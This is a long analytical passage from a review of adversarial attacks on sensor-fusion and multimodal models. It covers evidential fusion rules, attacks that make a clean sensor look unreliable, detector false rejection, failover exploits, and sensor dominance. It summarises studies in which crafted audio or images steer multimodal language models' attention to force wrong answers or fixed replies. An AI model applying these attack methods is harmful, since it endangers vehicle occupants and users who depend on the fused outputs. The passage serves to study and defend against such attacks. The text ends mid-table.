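An attack on the weight has a different objective, such as minimising u or maximising the weight that a gate assigns. For an evidential network, minimising u alone is a poor strategy, because any evidence lowers u and the attack might add evidence for the correct class. But it can work well on a view that already favours the wrong class with low confidence. If fog has left a camera network with slightly more evidence for the wrong class, the attacker only has to add to that evidence. The fused decision may then change even though the camera's predicted class does not.

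### Dempster's rule

TMC combines the views with Dempster's rule. For two views,

bₖ = (bₖ¹bₖ² + bₖ¹u² + bₖ²u¹) / (1 − C), u = u¹u² / (1 − C),

where the superscripts number the views and C is the conflict, the sum of bᵢ¹bⱼ² over all pairs of different classes.

Suppose a clean view has belief 0.8 in A, the correct class, and uncertainty 0.2, while an attacked view has belief 0.5 in B and uncertainty 0.5. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The fused belief in A is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.67, well above the fused belief in B, which is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.17.

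Now let the attack raise the belief in B to 0.98 and lower the uncertainty to 0.02. The rule multiplies each part of one opinion by each part of the other:

| Clean view | Attacked view | Product | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in A, 0.8 | Belief in B, 0.98 | 0.784 | Conflict |
| Belief in A, 0.8 | Uncertainty, 0.02 | 0.016 | A |
| Uncertainty, 0.2 | Belief in B, 0.98 | 0.196 | B |
| Uncertainty, 0.2 | Uncertainty, 0.02 | 0.004 | Uncertainty |

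The rule discards the conflict and divides the other three products by their sum, 0.216. This gives a belief of 0.91 for B and 0.07 for A, with a fused uncertainty of 0.019. The attacked view predicted B in both cases, and only its confidence changed.

Normalising makes the fused opinion look almost certain, even though the two views contradicted each other on 78 per cent of the total. If the rule counted the conflict as uncertainty instead of discarding it, the belief in B would be 0.196 and the uncertainty 0.788, and the system would have good reason not to act. Normalising scales A and B equally, so it doesn't affect which one wins. B wins because the rule multiplies the belief in A by the attacked view's tiny uncertainty, and the belief in B by the clean view's larger one. When each view supports a single class, the more certain view always wins.

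Conflict between the views produces a higher fused uncertainty than agreement does. If the second view had supported A with the same confidence, the result would have been 0.004 instead of 0.019. But *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the fused uncertainty can never exceed that of either view, because 1 − C is always at least as large as u¹ and u². The paper presents this as an advantage, which it is when the views are uncorrupted and their errors are independent. Under attack, however, a corrupted sensor that contradicts a clean one can leave the system more certain than it would have been with the clean sensor alone.

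The same paper limits the harm that an added view can do. If the original opinion has belief b in the correct class and uncertainty u°, adding a view with uncertainty uᵃ lowers that belief by at most

b (1 + u°) / (1/(1 − uᵃ) + u°).

For the clean view in the example, the limit is 0.09 if the added view's reported uncertainty is 0.9. If that uncertainty is 0.02, the limit is 0.79, almost the whole belief of 0.8. The guarantee therefore depends on the reported uncertainty, which the attacker can change.

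### Extra sensors and other rules

Dempster's rule takes a simpler form when written with evidence, as in *Enhancing Testing Time Robustness for Trusted Multi View Classification in the Wild* (2025):

eₖ = eₖ¹ + eₖ² + eₖ¹eₖ²/K.

In the example, the clean view has evidence of 8 for A and the attacked view has 98 for B. The product is zero for both classes, so the fused evidence is 8 for A and 98 for B. When views agree, the product makes their joint evidence grow quickly. Two clean views with 8 each give A 48, which is still less than B's 98, but three give A 248, so the fused prediction is A.

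This growth is justified only if the views are independent. If two branches read the same attacked image and each finds evidence of 8 for B, the rule gives B 48, against 8 from a single clean view. *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2026) tested several methods by adding four copies of an existing view. Average accuracy fell by 33.0 and 35.7 per cent for the two methods that suffered most, although the data contained no attack and no new information.

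Some designers have replaced Dempster's rule because of how it handles conflict. Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, propose a method called ECML, which averages the evidence. For two views this gives

bₖ = (bₖ¹u² + bₖ²u¹) / (u¹ + u²), u = 2u¹u² / (u¹ + u²).

This is a weighted average of the beliefs, with each view's weight proportional to 1/u. In the example, the attacked view's weight rises from 0.29 to 0.91 as its uncertainty falls from 0.5 to 0.02. The table compares three rules on the confident attack. The last column shows what the fused uncertainty would be if the second view had supported A just as strongly.

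| Rule | Fused evidence | Belief in B | Uncertainty | Uncertainty if the views agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | e¹ + e² + e¹e²/K | 0.91 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Adding | e¹ + e² | 0.91 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Averaging (ECML) | (e¹ + e²)/2 | 0.89 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

Xu and colleagues wanted conflict to increase uncertainty, but their formula for u doesn't depend on which classes the views support. A noisy view that reports high uncertainty raises the fused uncertainty, as intended, while a confidently wrong view lowers it. ECML has a separate measure of conflict, which would be 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 in this example, but uses it only to train the networks to agree on normal data.

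*A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) still treats this as an open problem and criticises existing evidential methods for assuming that more certain opinions always reduce overall uncertainty.

### Attacks on one view

In *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (May 2025) tested eight existing fusion methods. They ran PGD for ten steps on one randomly chosen view, changing each value by at most 8/255 (about 0.03) in total. The table gives the percentage accuracy of TMC and ECML, with standard deviations over five runs for accuracy under attack.

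| Dataset | TMC, clean | TMC, attacked | ECML, clean | ECML, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 91.85 | 17.79 ± 12.19 | 93.68 | 41.62 ± 9.92 |
| Scene | 67.71 | 18.19 ± 3.82 | 73.20 | 6.67 ± 3.02 |
| Leaves | 86.81 | 21.00 ± 5.20 | 94.63 | 54.40 ± 11.10 |
| NUS-WIDE | 35.67 | 15.42 ± 4.05 | 41.21 | 16.83 ± 8.12 |
| MSRC | 92.38 | 72.38 ± 17.92 | 92.38 | 80.00 ± 19.08 |
| Fashion | 95.40 | 31.28 ± 0.86 | 95.24 | 18.28 ± 2.99 |

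Both methods held up best on MSRC, but a spread of 18 or 19 points suggests that some runs lost very little accuracy and others a great deal. The spread on PIE is also too large to be sampling error alone. PIE has 680 images, and the experimenters tested on a fifth of them, so the random choice of test images would explain a standard deviation of only about 3 points. The rest must come from differences in training or in which view the attack hit.

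The clean and attacked results may come from different networks. TMC's clean results on PIE and Scene have exactly the same mean and spread as those Xu and colleagues published a year earlier. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the drops are so large.

Han and colleagues' 2022 extension of TMC adds a view that joins the features of all the others. The attack alters part of this view too, but the extended version kept 73.44 per cent accuracy on Leaves and 74.94 per cent on Fashion, far more than plain TMC. On PIE, its accuracy fell to 40.29 per cent. The accuracy of Predictive Dynamic Fusion, whose scoring steps amplify differences in confidence, fell from 90.88 to 11.28 per cent on PIE.

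Adversarial training was erratic. It raised ECML's accuracy under attack from 18.28 to 90.70 per cent on Fashion but lowered it from 41.62 to 7.50 on PIE. The extended TMC scored 1.47 per cent on PIE after adversarial training, which is what guessing among its 68 people would give, so the training itself may have failed. (Wang and colleagues' own defence reached 88.97 per cent there.)

On PIE, the attack also lowered ECML's estimated uncertainty. Wang and colleagues describe the attack only as PGD on one view and mention no objective involving uncertainty or fusion weights, so the drop was probably a by-product of an ordinary attack, as in the calculation with the training loss. Because ECML processes each view separately, the attack left the clean views' evidence unchanged. The fused uncertainty could therefore fall only if the attacked view produced more evidence. Under ECML's rule, more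 evidence means a larger fusion weight, so on average the attack gave the attacked view more influence.

It is unknown how much of the lost accuracy this explains, because the experiment did not test the same networks with fixed weights. Fusion without confidence weighting is also vulnerable. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) found that an attack on any one stream could make standard fusion models fail, even when the clean streams contained enough information to get the right answer. A fixed-weight version of TMC might also have lost 70 points on PIE, or it might have lost only 30.

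The results are also weaker evidence about physical sensors than the phrase "one view" suggests. The three views in PIE are the brightness values of a face photograph and two descriptions of its texture. Altering the photograph would change all three, but this attack changed one set of features and left the others unchanged. Mathematically, this is an attack on a single source, but it doesn't represent an attack on one of two separate sensors, such as a camera and a LiDAR on a car.

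### Streams that fail without an attacker

Random noise usually raises a network's uncertainty, but not always enough to make the fusion rule ignore the noisy view. *Enhancing Testing Time Robustness* replaced one view in a dataset of bird pictures and descriptions with pure noise. The view's uncertainty was typically between 0.7 and 1.0, which left evidence of up to about 4 in a task with ten classes. The fusion rule still used this evidence, although it had no connection to the bird. In a second test, adding strong noise to half of the views reduced the accuracy of Dempster's rule from 97.08 to 65.33 per cent on the birds and from 97.69 to 88.08 per cent on PIE. The loss on PIE was under 10 points, compared with 74 for TMC under a far smaller but targeted change, although the two studies trained their networks differently.

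*Enhancing Testing Time Robustness for Trusted Multi View Classification in the Wild* proposes shrinking the evidence from any view whose uncertainty is unusually high. This helped against noise, but it would not catch an attack that makes a view unusually certain.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (August 2026) examined streams that fail while remaining confident. It simulated these failures by shifting and rescaling one stream's data and adding noise. Confidence-gated fusion did no better than plain averaging. The clearest case was CMU-MOSI, a set of video clips labelled as positive or negative. When the language stream failed, both methods had an error of 0.511, no better than guessing, while the intact sound and picture stream alone had an error of 0.431.

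The paper attributes the tie to the failed streams' continued confidence, but the tie would have occurred anyway. Each system had two streams and two classes, and weighted each stream by the probability it gave its preferred class. In that setup, confidence weighting can never change the decision made by plain averaging, because the stream further from 0.5 already determines that decision and weighting only increases its influence. For example, suppose a healthy stream gives class A a probability of 0.6 and a failed one gives it 0.1. Plain averaging yields 0.35 and confidence weighting, with weights of 0.6 and 0.9, yields 0.30, so both choose B.

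The error rates are better evidence for the paper's explanation. If the failed stream had become unsure, with probabilities near 0.5, the healthy stream would have decided most cases even under plain averaging. The paper's own weighting rule, which also factors in how far each stream's data has drifted from normal, reduced the error to 0.431. The rule measures drift over many inputs, so changing a single input would barely affect the measurement.

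### Whether separate uncertainties are comparable

All these rules assume that an uncertainty of 0.2 from the camera network means the same as 0.2 from the LiDAR network. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* Their argument starts from a fixed pattern of evidence r, whose values add up to R. If one network outputs t times this pattern, its uncertainty is

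u = K / (K + tR),

which falls as t grows, even though the relative support for each class stays the same. With two classes, evidence of 4 and 1 gives an uncertainty of 0.29, while 40 and 10 gives 0.04. Both networks prefer the first class by four to one, but Dempster's rule gives the second far more influence.

When each network is trained separately, the loss rewards evidence for the correct class and discourages evidence for the others, but it does not require equally reliable networks to produce equal total evidence. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed only the depth of one network and got a markedly different uncertainty for the same input. On a standard image dataset, views with the same reported uncertainty also differed in accuracy.

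A mismatch in evidence scale makes some sensors more valuable to an attacker than others. If the camera network normally outputs evidence of about 100 and the LiDAR network about 8, an ordinary camera misclassification outweighs a correct LiDAR classification. An attacker who controls the LiDAR would have to push its evidence far outside its usual range to outweigh the camera.

The overall level of evidence also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' tests without attacks, ECML was right on 95.29 per cent of PIE images, but its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 87.05 points. Its average confidence must therefore have been between about 8 and 18 per cent. The clean views evidently produced little evidence relative to the 68 classes, so an attacked view may not need much to outweigh them. This could partly explain the losses on PIE in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

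One remedy is to recalibrate each network on held-out data. Zhang and colleagues compared this, and rescaling each network's evidence, with a joint router that reads all the views before it assigns weights. The router was more accurate than the better of the two methods that adjust each network separately, by 0.91 points on average over six datasets. On clean data, comparing confidence across networks therefore seems to be a modest problem once each network has been calibrated.

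Calibration also has a limit that no amount of data removes. Let s be the statistics that the networks report about themselves and w* the best weights for a given input. If the loss curves upwards in the weights at a rate of at least μ, any rule that uses only s has an average excess loss of at least

(μ/2) · E[Var(w* | s)].

For example, suppose the camera and the LiDAR disagree and both report their usual confidence. The camera is wrong in half of these cases and the LiDAR in the other half. The best weights are opposite in the two halves, but s is identical, so the rule has to use the same weights for both. An attacker who makes a false view look normal creates this situation. A joint router can do better only if the views contain some other sign of which one is wrong.

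There is limited evidence that the router finds such signs. Its average weight for each network had a correlation of 0.78 with that network's overall accuracy, but on individual inputs, the correlation between a network's weight and whether it was right was only 0.18. The router had mainly learned which views are usually better, and this is less useful against an attack on a normally reliable sensor.

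Zhang and colleagues also multiplied each view's features by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.99 at test time. The router was the most accurate method in nine of ten comparisons, although its accuracy on LandUse, a set of aerial images, was 64 to 65 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in the main benchmark. Part of its advantage may come from a step before the router that normalises each view's features, which removes much of any change in scale. The study did not test perturbations chosen to mislead the router, which are much harder to withstand than random rescaling.

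## Making a clean sensor look unreliable

An attacker can get a car to ignore its LiDAR by making the LiDAR look unreliable, without making another sensor look better. If the gate reads all the streams together, a change to the camera image alone may lower the LiDAR's weight. Otherwise, the attacker can disturb the LiDAR just enough for the system to treat it as unreliable. Researchers have measured shifts of weight between streams in audio-video models and unwarranted distrust of inputs in image classifiers. Few of these experiments used a fusion system with separate physical sensors.

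### A change to one stream that lowers another's weight

With a softmax gate that reads both streams, a small change to stream 1 can alter both scores. The fused result then changes by

dz = w₁ dh₁ + w₁(1 − w₁)(h₁ − h₂)(ds₁ − ds₂).

If the gate scores each stream from its own data, ds₂ is zero. With a joint gate, the attacker can also widen the gap between the scores by lowering s₂. This matters most when s₁ cannot rise much further, for example because the design keeps scores within a fixed range.

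An attack can make a system discount a clean sensor even if the system has no learned component. In FusionRipper, false GPS readings led Apollo's innovation gate to reject correct LiDAR positions.

*Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Song et al., 2023) describes a learned gate with the connections an attacker would need to make a clean sensor look unreliable. A camera network and a LiDAR network each propose objects, with a confidence and an uncertainty for each one. The gate takes features from both networks and replaces both sets of confidences, so the camera image can affect the confidence of a LiDAR detection.

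In their tests with artificial glare on the camera images, the gate raised average precision on the easiest objects from 87.89 to 90.43 per cent, about the same as its score on clean images. With PGD perturbations instead of glare, the gate raised precision from 87.77 to 89.36 per cent, but the gain on moderately difficult objects was only 0.09 points. The perturbations did not target the gate, so it remains untested whether a camera image could make this gate discount a sound LiDAR detection.

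### An added sound that attracts attention

*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a change to the sound alone can shift a model's attention between streams. Its main target was VideoLLaMA2, which answers questions about video clips. The model turns the picture, the sound and the question into sequences of feature vectors, called tokens, and combines them through 28 layers of attention. The attention each stream's tokens receive plays a similar role to a gate, though the model has no single gate.

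The attacker adds the same ten-second sound to every clip, repeating it in longer clips, and leaves the picture and the question unchanged. Hussain and colleagues optimised a separate sound for each of six objectives. One increases total attention to the audio tokens, and another reduces total attention to the video tokens. A third pushes the audio encoder's output away from its output on the clean sound. They counted how many correct answers each sound made wrong on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that often require both sound and picture.

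| Objective of the added sound | Attention to audio | Attention to video | Correct answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.01 | 15.50 | – |
| Draw attention to audio | 21.49 | 13.85 | 56.21% |
| Pull attention from video | 14.03 | 13.49 | 18.72% |
| Change the encoder's output | 13.55 | 13.96 | 89.12% |
| Change the model's hidden states | 13.55 | 14.43 | 15.13% |
| All six objectives together | 29.23 | 13.30 | 96.03% |

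The attention figures are averages over layers and tokens. They appear to be pre-softmax scores, so they show which way attention shifted but not what share each stream received.

The sound designed to attract attention more than doubled the audio attention score, raising it above the video score. Pulling attention away from video was harder. The attack designed to do this lowered the video score by 13 per cent, while the encoder attack, which did not target attention, lowered it by 10 per cent.

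The attacks on the encoder and on the hidden states produced the same audio score and similar video scores, but the encoder attack flipped 89 per cent of the answers and the hidden-state attack only 15 per cent. The average shift in attention therefore explains little of the encoder attack's success, and the content of the audio tokens must matter more. In the formula above, the encoder attack produces a large dh₁. An attack on attention may merely move weight towards tokens that still describe the sound fairly well.

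The encoder is also a more direct target than attention because it processes the altered sound first. An attack on attention has to work through the encoder, and corrupting the encoder's output shifted attention anyway. Pursuing all six objectives together raised the flip rate by only 7 points over attacking the encoder alone. For an attacker with full access to this model, changing the attention weights added at most modestly to the effect of changing the content.

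Still, a sound optimised only to attract attention flipped more than half of the answers. The shift in attention may not have caused all of those flips, because the sound also changed the content of the audio tokens. Two attacks of similar loudness give a rough baseline. The attack on hidden states flipped 15 per cent of the answers, and one that scrambled the attention pattern flipped 17 per cent. Compared with that baseline, the attack on video attention had little effect.

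The result is also uncertain. Hussain and colleagues report that accuracy under this attack fell only from 95.6 to 92.0 per cent. That is impossible on the same questions if 18.72 per cent of the correct answers flipped, because correcting all of the 4.4 per cent that the model had got wrong would not make up the loss. On the other hand, attacking video attention only in layers 11 to 18 flipped 27.92 per cent, so the attack on all layers had not found the best solution.

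All these attacks need full access to the model. They also alter the digital recording directly, so the added sound does not have to work after being played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone in a room. In the attention-raising attack, the added sound is large relative to the original, with over 90 per cent as much energy.

The attacks also transferred poorly. On Music-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances, the attention-raising sound flipped 9.81 per cent of correct answers. On AVSD, where the model describes a scene in its own words, it spoiled 43.85 per cent of the descriptions, but all the attacks had high success rates there, from 42 to 59 per cent.

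On Whisper, a speech recogniser with no video stream, the attention-raising sound succeeded in 9.25 per cent of cases, compared with 97.38 per cent for the encoder attack. To test transfer between audio-video models, Hussain and colleagues used only the attack that lowers the probability of the correct answer. It flipped 10.27 per cent of answers on VideoLLaMA2 and less than 5 per cent on two Qwen models. On one of these, Qwen 2.5 Omni, the attention-raising objective left the audio attention score almost unchanged, at 12.88 compared with 13.01 without an attack.

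### When the attacker cannot predict the other stream

Shifting attention may be more useful when the attacker does not know what the clean stream will contain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Attention Hijacking*, using models that answer questions about images. The user's question is the clean stream, and the attacker alters the image to make the model give a fixed reply, such as a refusal.

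Ordinary PGD shifted attention towards the image in some layers, although its objective did not include attention. When the altered image was paired with a new question, the attack tended to succeed if this pattern persisted and fail if it did not. Wang and colleagues therefore added a term to the objective that favours images receiving at least 1.5 times as much attention per token as the text.

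They measured the effect of this term on the model InternVL-2.5. With the question used during optimisation, the attack succeeded every time, with or without the term. With questions unrelated to the image, it succeeded in 99.6 per cent of cases with the term and 14.0 per cent without it. Steering attention therefore made the reply almost independent of the question.

The same advantage might carry over to sensor fusion, because an attacker who alters a camera image rarely knows exactly what the LiDAR will measure next. The experiment does not establish this, since it used only images and text and gave the attacker full access to the model. The benefit was also smaller when the attacker altered the text instead of the image. Plain PGD then succeeded on 91.0 per cent of unrelated questions, and steering attention raised this to 98.0 per cent.

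Wrong answers do not always coincide with more attention to corrupted material. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) examined attacks that add speech or on-screen text to part of a video clip. When the text covered half of the clip and the question concerned the picture, that half received 52.5 per cent of the attention to video before wrong answers and 44.3 per cent before correct ones. The pattern was similar for added speech and questions about sound. When the attack was in one stream and the question concerned the other, the difference was small or reversed. These figures cover only attention within the attacked stream, so they would miss a shift from one stream to another.

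*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes suppressing attention to unaltered features as one way to derail a model's reasoning. Of the 65 studies it characterises in detail, 58 involve images or video and only nine involve audio.

### Raising a clean stream's uncertainty

If a gate scores each stream separately, changes to the camera image do not affect the LiDAR's score, so an attacker has to disturb the LiDAR itself to lower it. An attacker who also falsifies the camera image has to attack both sensors. Disturbing the LiDAR is the easier task, because it only has to look unreliable, whereas the camera has to show a convincing false scene. Disturbing the LiDAR alone may be enough in some conditions, such as dense fog, where an ordinary camera is already close to useless.

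Making a clean sensor look unreliable is an underconfidence attack. Ledda and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a hospital that carries out needless tests because an attacker has raised the uncertainty attached to patients' data. They did not test such an attack on a fusion system.

Galil and El-Yaniv showed that an attack can lower a network's confidence without changing any of its predictions. A camera network under such an attack might still recognise a pedestrian, but with so little confidence that the fusion rule gives the detection almost no weight.

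The fusion rule determines how much uncertainty the attacker needs to add. In the earlier example of Dempster's rule, the clean view had evidence of 8 for class A, and the attacked view had evidence of 2 for class B (a belief of 0.5). The fused result favoured A, the class with more evidence, but B wins once a disturbance cuts the clean view's evidence below 2. At that point, the clean view's uncertainty has risen from 0.2 to just over 0.5, but it still predicts A, and the attacked view is no more confident than before.

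URMF's exponential rule limits how much an attacker can gain by raising a clean stream's variance. It scores each stream by its inverse variance, which cannot fall below zero. If both streams start with a variance of 0.5, each has a score of about 2. Raising the clean stream's variance to infinity then gives the other stream a weight of only 0.88, while lowering the other stream's variance to 0.1 instead gives it a weight of 0.9997. Under the ordinary inverse-variance rule, the other stream's weight approaches 1 as the clean stream's variance grows.

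### Detectors that reject normal images

Some systems use an *out-of-distribution detector*, which scores how closely an input resembles the training data and rejects it if the score is too low. An attacker can try to make the detector accept an unfamiliar input or reject a normal one. Rejecting normal inputs would remove a working sensor from the fusion.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested both. The normal images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from eight other datasets. The attacks used PGD directly on each detector and changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table gives the probability that the detector scores a normal image as more normal than an unfamiliar one, where 0.5 is chance.

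| Detector | No attack | Normal images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class centres | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Highest class probability | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The first two rows both use a vision transformer. With the distance-based detector, altering only the normal images reduced the probability from 0.995 to 0.136. Any threshold that rejected 90 per cent of the unfamiliar images would then also reject at least 84 per cent of the altered normal ones.

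Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that detectors based on distance were more vulnerable to false rejection, and those based on class probability to false acceptance. This held for all six networks on which they compared the two methods, and also when CIFAR-100 provided the normal images. The difference is probably geometric. A normal image can move away from a class centre in many directions, but an unfamiliar image has to move towards one to look normal. With class probabilities, a normal image on the boundary between two classes may still have a probability near 0.5 for each, which is higher than some unfamiliar images reach.

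*Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) found the same imbalance for an entropy-based detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector's score fell from 89.88 to 47.42 per cent when the attack altered only normal images, and to 13.77 per cent when it altered only unfamiliar ones. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020), several standard detectors failed drastically even when attacks were limited to much smaller perturbations.

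A defence against false acceptance may not prevent false rejection. ATOM learns from altered unfamiliar images but not from altered normal ones, and its score fell to 0.156 when the attack altered normal images. ATD, the defence that Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose, learns from both and kept a score of 0.837 under the same attack, though this training somewhat lowered its score on unaltered data.

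Making the detector flag an image is a different task from changing the image's predicted class. For a defence called OSAD, the detection score was 0.813 under an attack on the classifier and 0.544 under an attack on the detector. An attacker who wants a sensor rejected therefore has to target the rejection test. These experiments gave the attacker full access and altered single images digitally, so they are weak evidence of what someone could achieve with a light beside the road.

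### Switching to the remaining sensor

Disabling a physical sensor can take much less precision. In 2015, Petit and colleagues blinded a camera with bright light, according to *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022). *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023) reports that their attacks on a camera and a LiDAR used laser pointers and cheap LEDs. Yan and colleagues later blinded the cameras of a Tesla Model S and jammed its radar and ultrasonic sensors.

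A fusion system may respond to such a disturbance with *failover*, dropping the affected sensor and continuing with the others. This is sensible after an ordinary fault, but it gives the remaining sensors more influence. Suppose a car takes the median of three distance readings. The LiDAR and the radar correctly measure 20 metres, and an attacked camera gives 40, so the median is 20. If a disturbance makes the system drop the LiDAR, the median of the other two readings is 30 metres. The system can detect that they disagree but has no third reading to help determine which is wrong. If it also drops the radar, the result is 40 metres, and there is no longer a disagreement that could trigger an alarm.

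The attacker only needs to push the disturbed sensors past the rejection threshold, not control what they report. If the system waits before readmitting a sensor, a brief disturbance can keep it excluded well after the disturbance ends. With a ten-second wait, for instance, a one-second disturbance might remove the sensor for eleven seconds.

The separate steps have some experimental support. Researchers have blinded sensors on real vehicles, and attacks on image detectors have caused them to reject normal inputs. In the glare test by Lou and colleagues, the LiDAR was correct and precision stayed normal, which suggests that the system could rely mostly on the LiDAR once the camera became unreliable. None of these experiments combined the steps by making a system reject a good sensor and then follow a falsified one. *SoK* (2025) found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation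 had been tested against a system that fuses sensors.

A designer can program the vehicle to stop rather than rely on the remaining sensor. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, saw this response in an autonomous vehicle with a LiDAR and cameras. They installed dormant malware in the LiDAR and triggered it with a light signal from about 30 metres away. The LiDAR stopped sending data and the vehicle made an emergency stop, although its camera showed a clear path.

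That response prevents the attacker from steering the vehicle through the camera, but it lets them stop the vehicle whenever they choose. The experiment was a single demonstration and does not show that the attack is easy, because the LiDAR's manufacturer helped install the malware in a test version of its software. The experiment also shows that a failover rule may react only to missing data. In another run, the malware kept sending data but deleted the laser returns from a traffic barrel ahead. The vehicle hit the barrel without stopping, even though its cameras were unaffected.

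## Networks that depend mostly on one sensor

Training can leave a network relying mostly on one sensor and making little use of another that works properly, even without an attack. This is called *modality dominance*. It can develop with or without a gate, and it affects how much an attacker gains by controlling each sensor.

### How one stream wins during training

Engineers usually train all branches of a fusion network jointly, using one loss on the final output. Once one branch predicts the training labels well, the loss and its gradient are small, so the other branches learn little.

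Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that this happens in a simple late-fusion network. Each of two streams passes through a one-layer encoder, and the network adds the outputs to score each class. Let Γ measure how closely an encoder's best unit matches the feature that identifies a given class in its stream. Early in training, each step changes Γ to approximately

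Γ + ηA Γ^(q−1), with q ≥ 3,

where η is the learning rate, A depends on the strength of the signal in that stream, and q comes from the activation function. Γ therefore grows faster the larger it already is, and a small lead widens quickly. Suppose q is 3, A is the same for both streams, and their values start at 0.011 and 0.010. By the time the leading encoder reaches 1, the other has reached only about 0.1. In the theorem, the losing encoder stays near its random starting level until training has almost finished.

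The stream with the stronger signal usually wins, but the outcome also depends on the random starting weights, so even a much weaker stream has some chance. The streams compete separately for each class, so a network could end up relying on the camera for pedestrians and on the LiDAR for lorries.

Training accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the joint network classifies all its training data correctly. The losing stream still contains useful information, since the same encoder learns that stream's features well when trained alone. Huang and colleagues also trained a network to classify items from pictures and text. For some classes, such as fabric, the picture encoder from joint training got every item wrong, although a network trained only on pictures recognised some of them.

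Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, propose that a joint network comes to rely on whichever stream it learns from fastest, which may not be the most reliable one. In one of their tests, each example paired a grey image of a handwritten digit with a coloured one. The colour strongly indicated the digit in the training data but not in the validation data. A network that used only the grey images was right 99 per cent of the time, while the joint network was right 45 per cent of the time.

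At several layers of these joint networks, a small learned gating network took averaged features from both branches and scaled each feature channel by a sigmoid value. A gate with access to both streams therefore does not by itself prevent one sensor from dominating. It is trained on the same loss as the branches, and that loss favours opening the channels that already predict well.

### Measuring dependence on a stream

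The simplest test is to remove a stream and see how much accuracy falls. Wu and colleagues use a version of this for networks whose branches exchange information. They replace what one branch receives from the other with its average over the training data, which removes anything specific to the current input. If the branch's accuracy is A before the change and A′ afterwards, the *conditional utilisation rate* of the other stream is

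u = (A − A′) / A.

In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images, the colour branch lost 63 per cent of its accuracy without information about depth (a rate of 0.63 for depth), whereas the depth branch lost only 1 per cent without information about colour (a rate of 0.01 for colour).

This test requires a trained network, so Wu and colleagues use gradients to track dependence during training. At each training step, they divide the squared length of the gradient for a group of parameters by the squared length of those parameters, then add up the results over the steps. They compare the total for the parameters that bring in the other stream with the total for the branch's own parameters. The resulting imbalances had a similar distribution to those in the utilisation rates.

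The same measure can guide training. When the imbalance is too large, the algorithm temporarily replaces one branch's gate values with their recent averages, so that the branch has to learn more from its own data. In the digit test, this raised accuracy from 45 to 91 per cent. The effect was smaller in the gesture networks, where the average difference between the two utilisation rates fell only from about 0.4 to 0.3.

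Neither removing a sensor stream nor measuring learning speed tests how easily someone could mislead the network. Removing a stream only takes evidence away, while an attack can make the stream provide evidence for the wrong answer.

### From dependence to vulnerability

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derive a bound that connects the two. Their network encodes two streams separately, joins the features and applies a linear classifier, whose weights stay fixed after training. For the correct class and its closest rival, three quantities describe each stream m:

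- the margin ζₘ, which is the distance of the stream's features from the boundary between the two classes;
- the weight cₘ, which is how strongly the classifier uses that margin;
- the sensitivity τₘ, which is the most the margin can change per unit of change in the input.

The lead of the correct class is then

L = c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β,

where β is a constant that does not depend on the input. A change of length d in stream 1 moves its margin by at most τ₁d and therefore reduces the lead by at most c₁τ₁d. So an attack on stream 1 alone cannot change the decision unless its length is at least

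L / (c₁τ₁).

For an attack on both streams, the denominator is √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²).

Suppose the lead is 1.2. The audio has a weight of 2 and a sensitivity of 2, while the picture has a weight of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1. The network is safe against any change to the audio shorter than 1.2/4 = 0.3, and against any change to the picture shorter than 1.2/0.5 = 2.4. If the attacker can change both, the safe length is 0.298, so an attacker who already controls the audio would gain very little from controlling the picture too.

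Dominance can reduce the safe length by giving the preferred stream a larger weight and by leaving the other stream undertrained, with a small margin that adds little to the lead. But sensitivity matters as much as weight. If the audio's sensitivity were 0.2 instead of 2, the product of its weight and sensitivity would be 0.4, and the picture would be the easier target despite having a quarter of the weight.

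These lengths are lower bounds, so a real attack may need a larger change. The formula also treats the weights as fixed, but in a network with a gate, changing the input can change the weights too.

### A network that prefers sound

Yang and colleagues tested attacks on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of ten-second video clips showing 31 kinds of human action, such as playing an instrument. They used PGD to attack one stream at a time, with the same limit on the Euclidean length of the change. The table shows percentage accuracy for three ways of training the network.

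| Training | No attack | Picture attacked | Audio attacked | Picture missing | Audio missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
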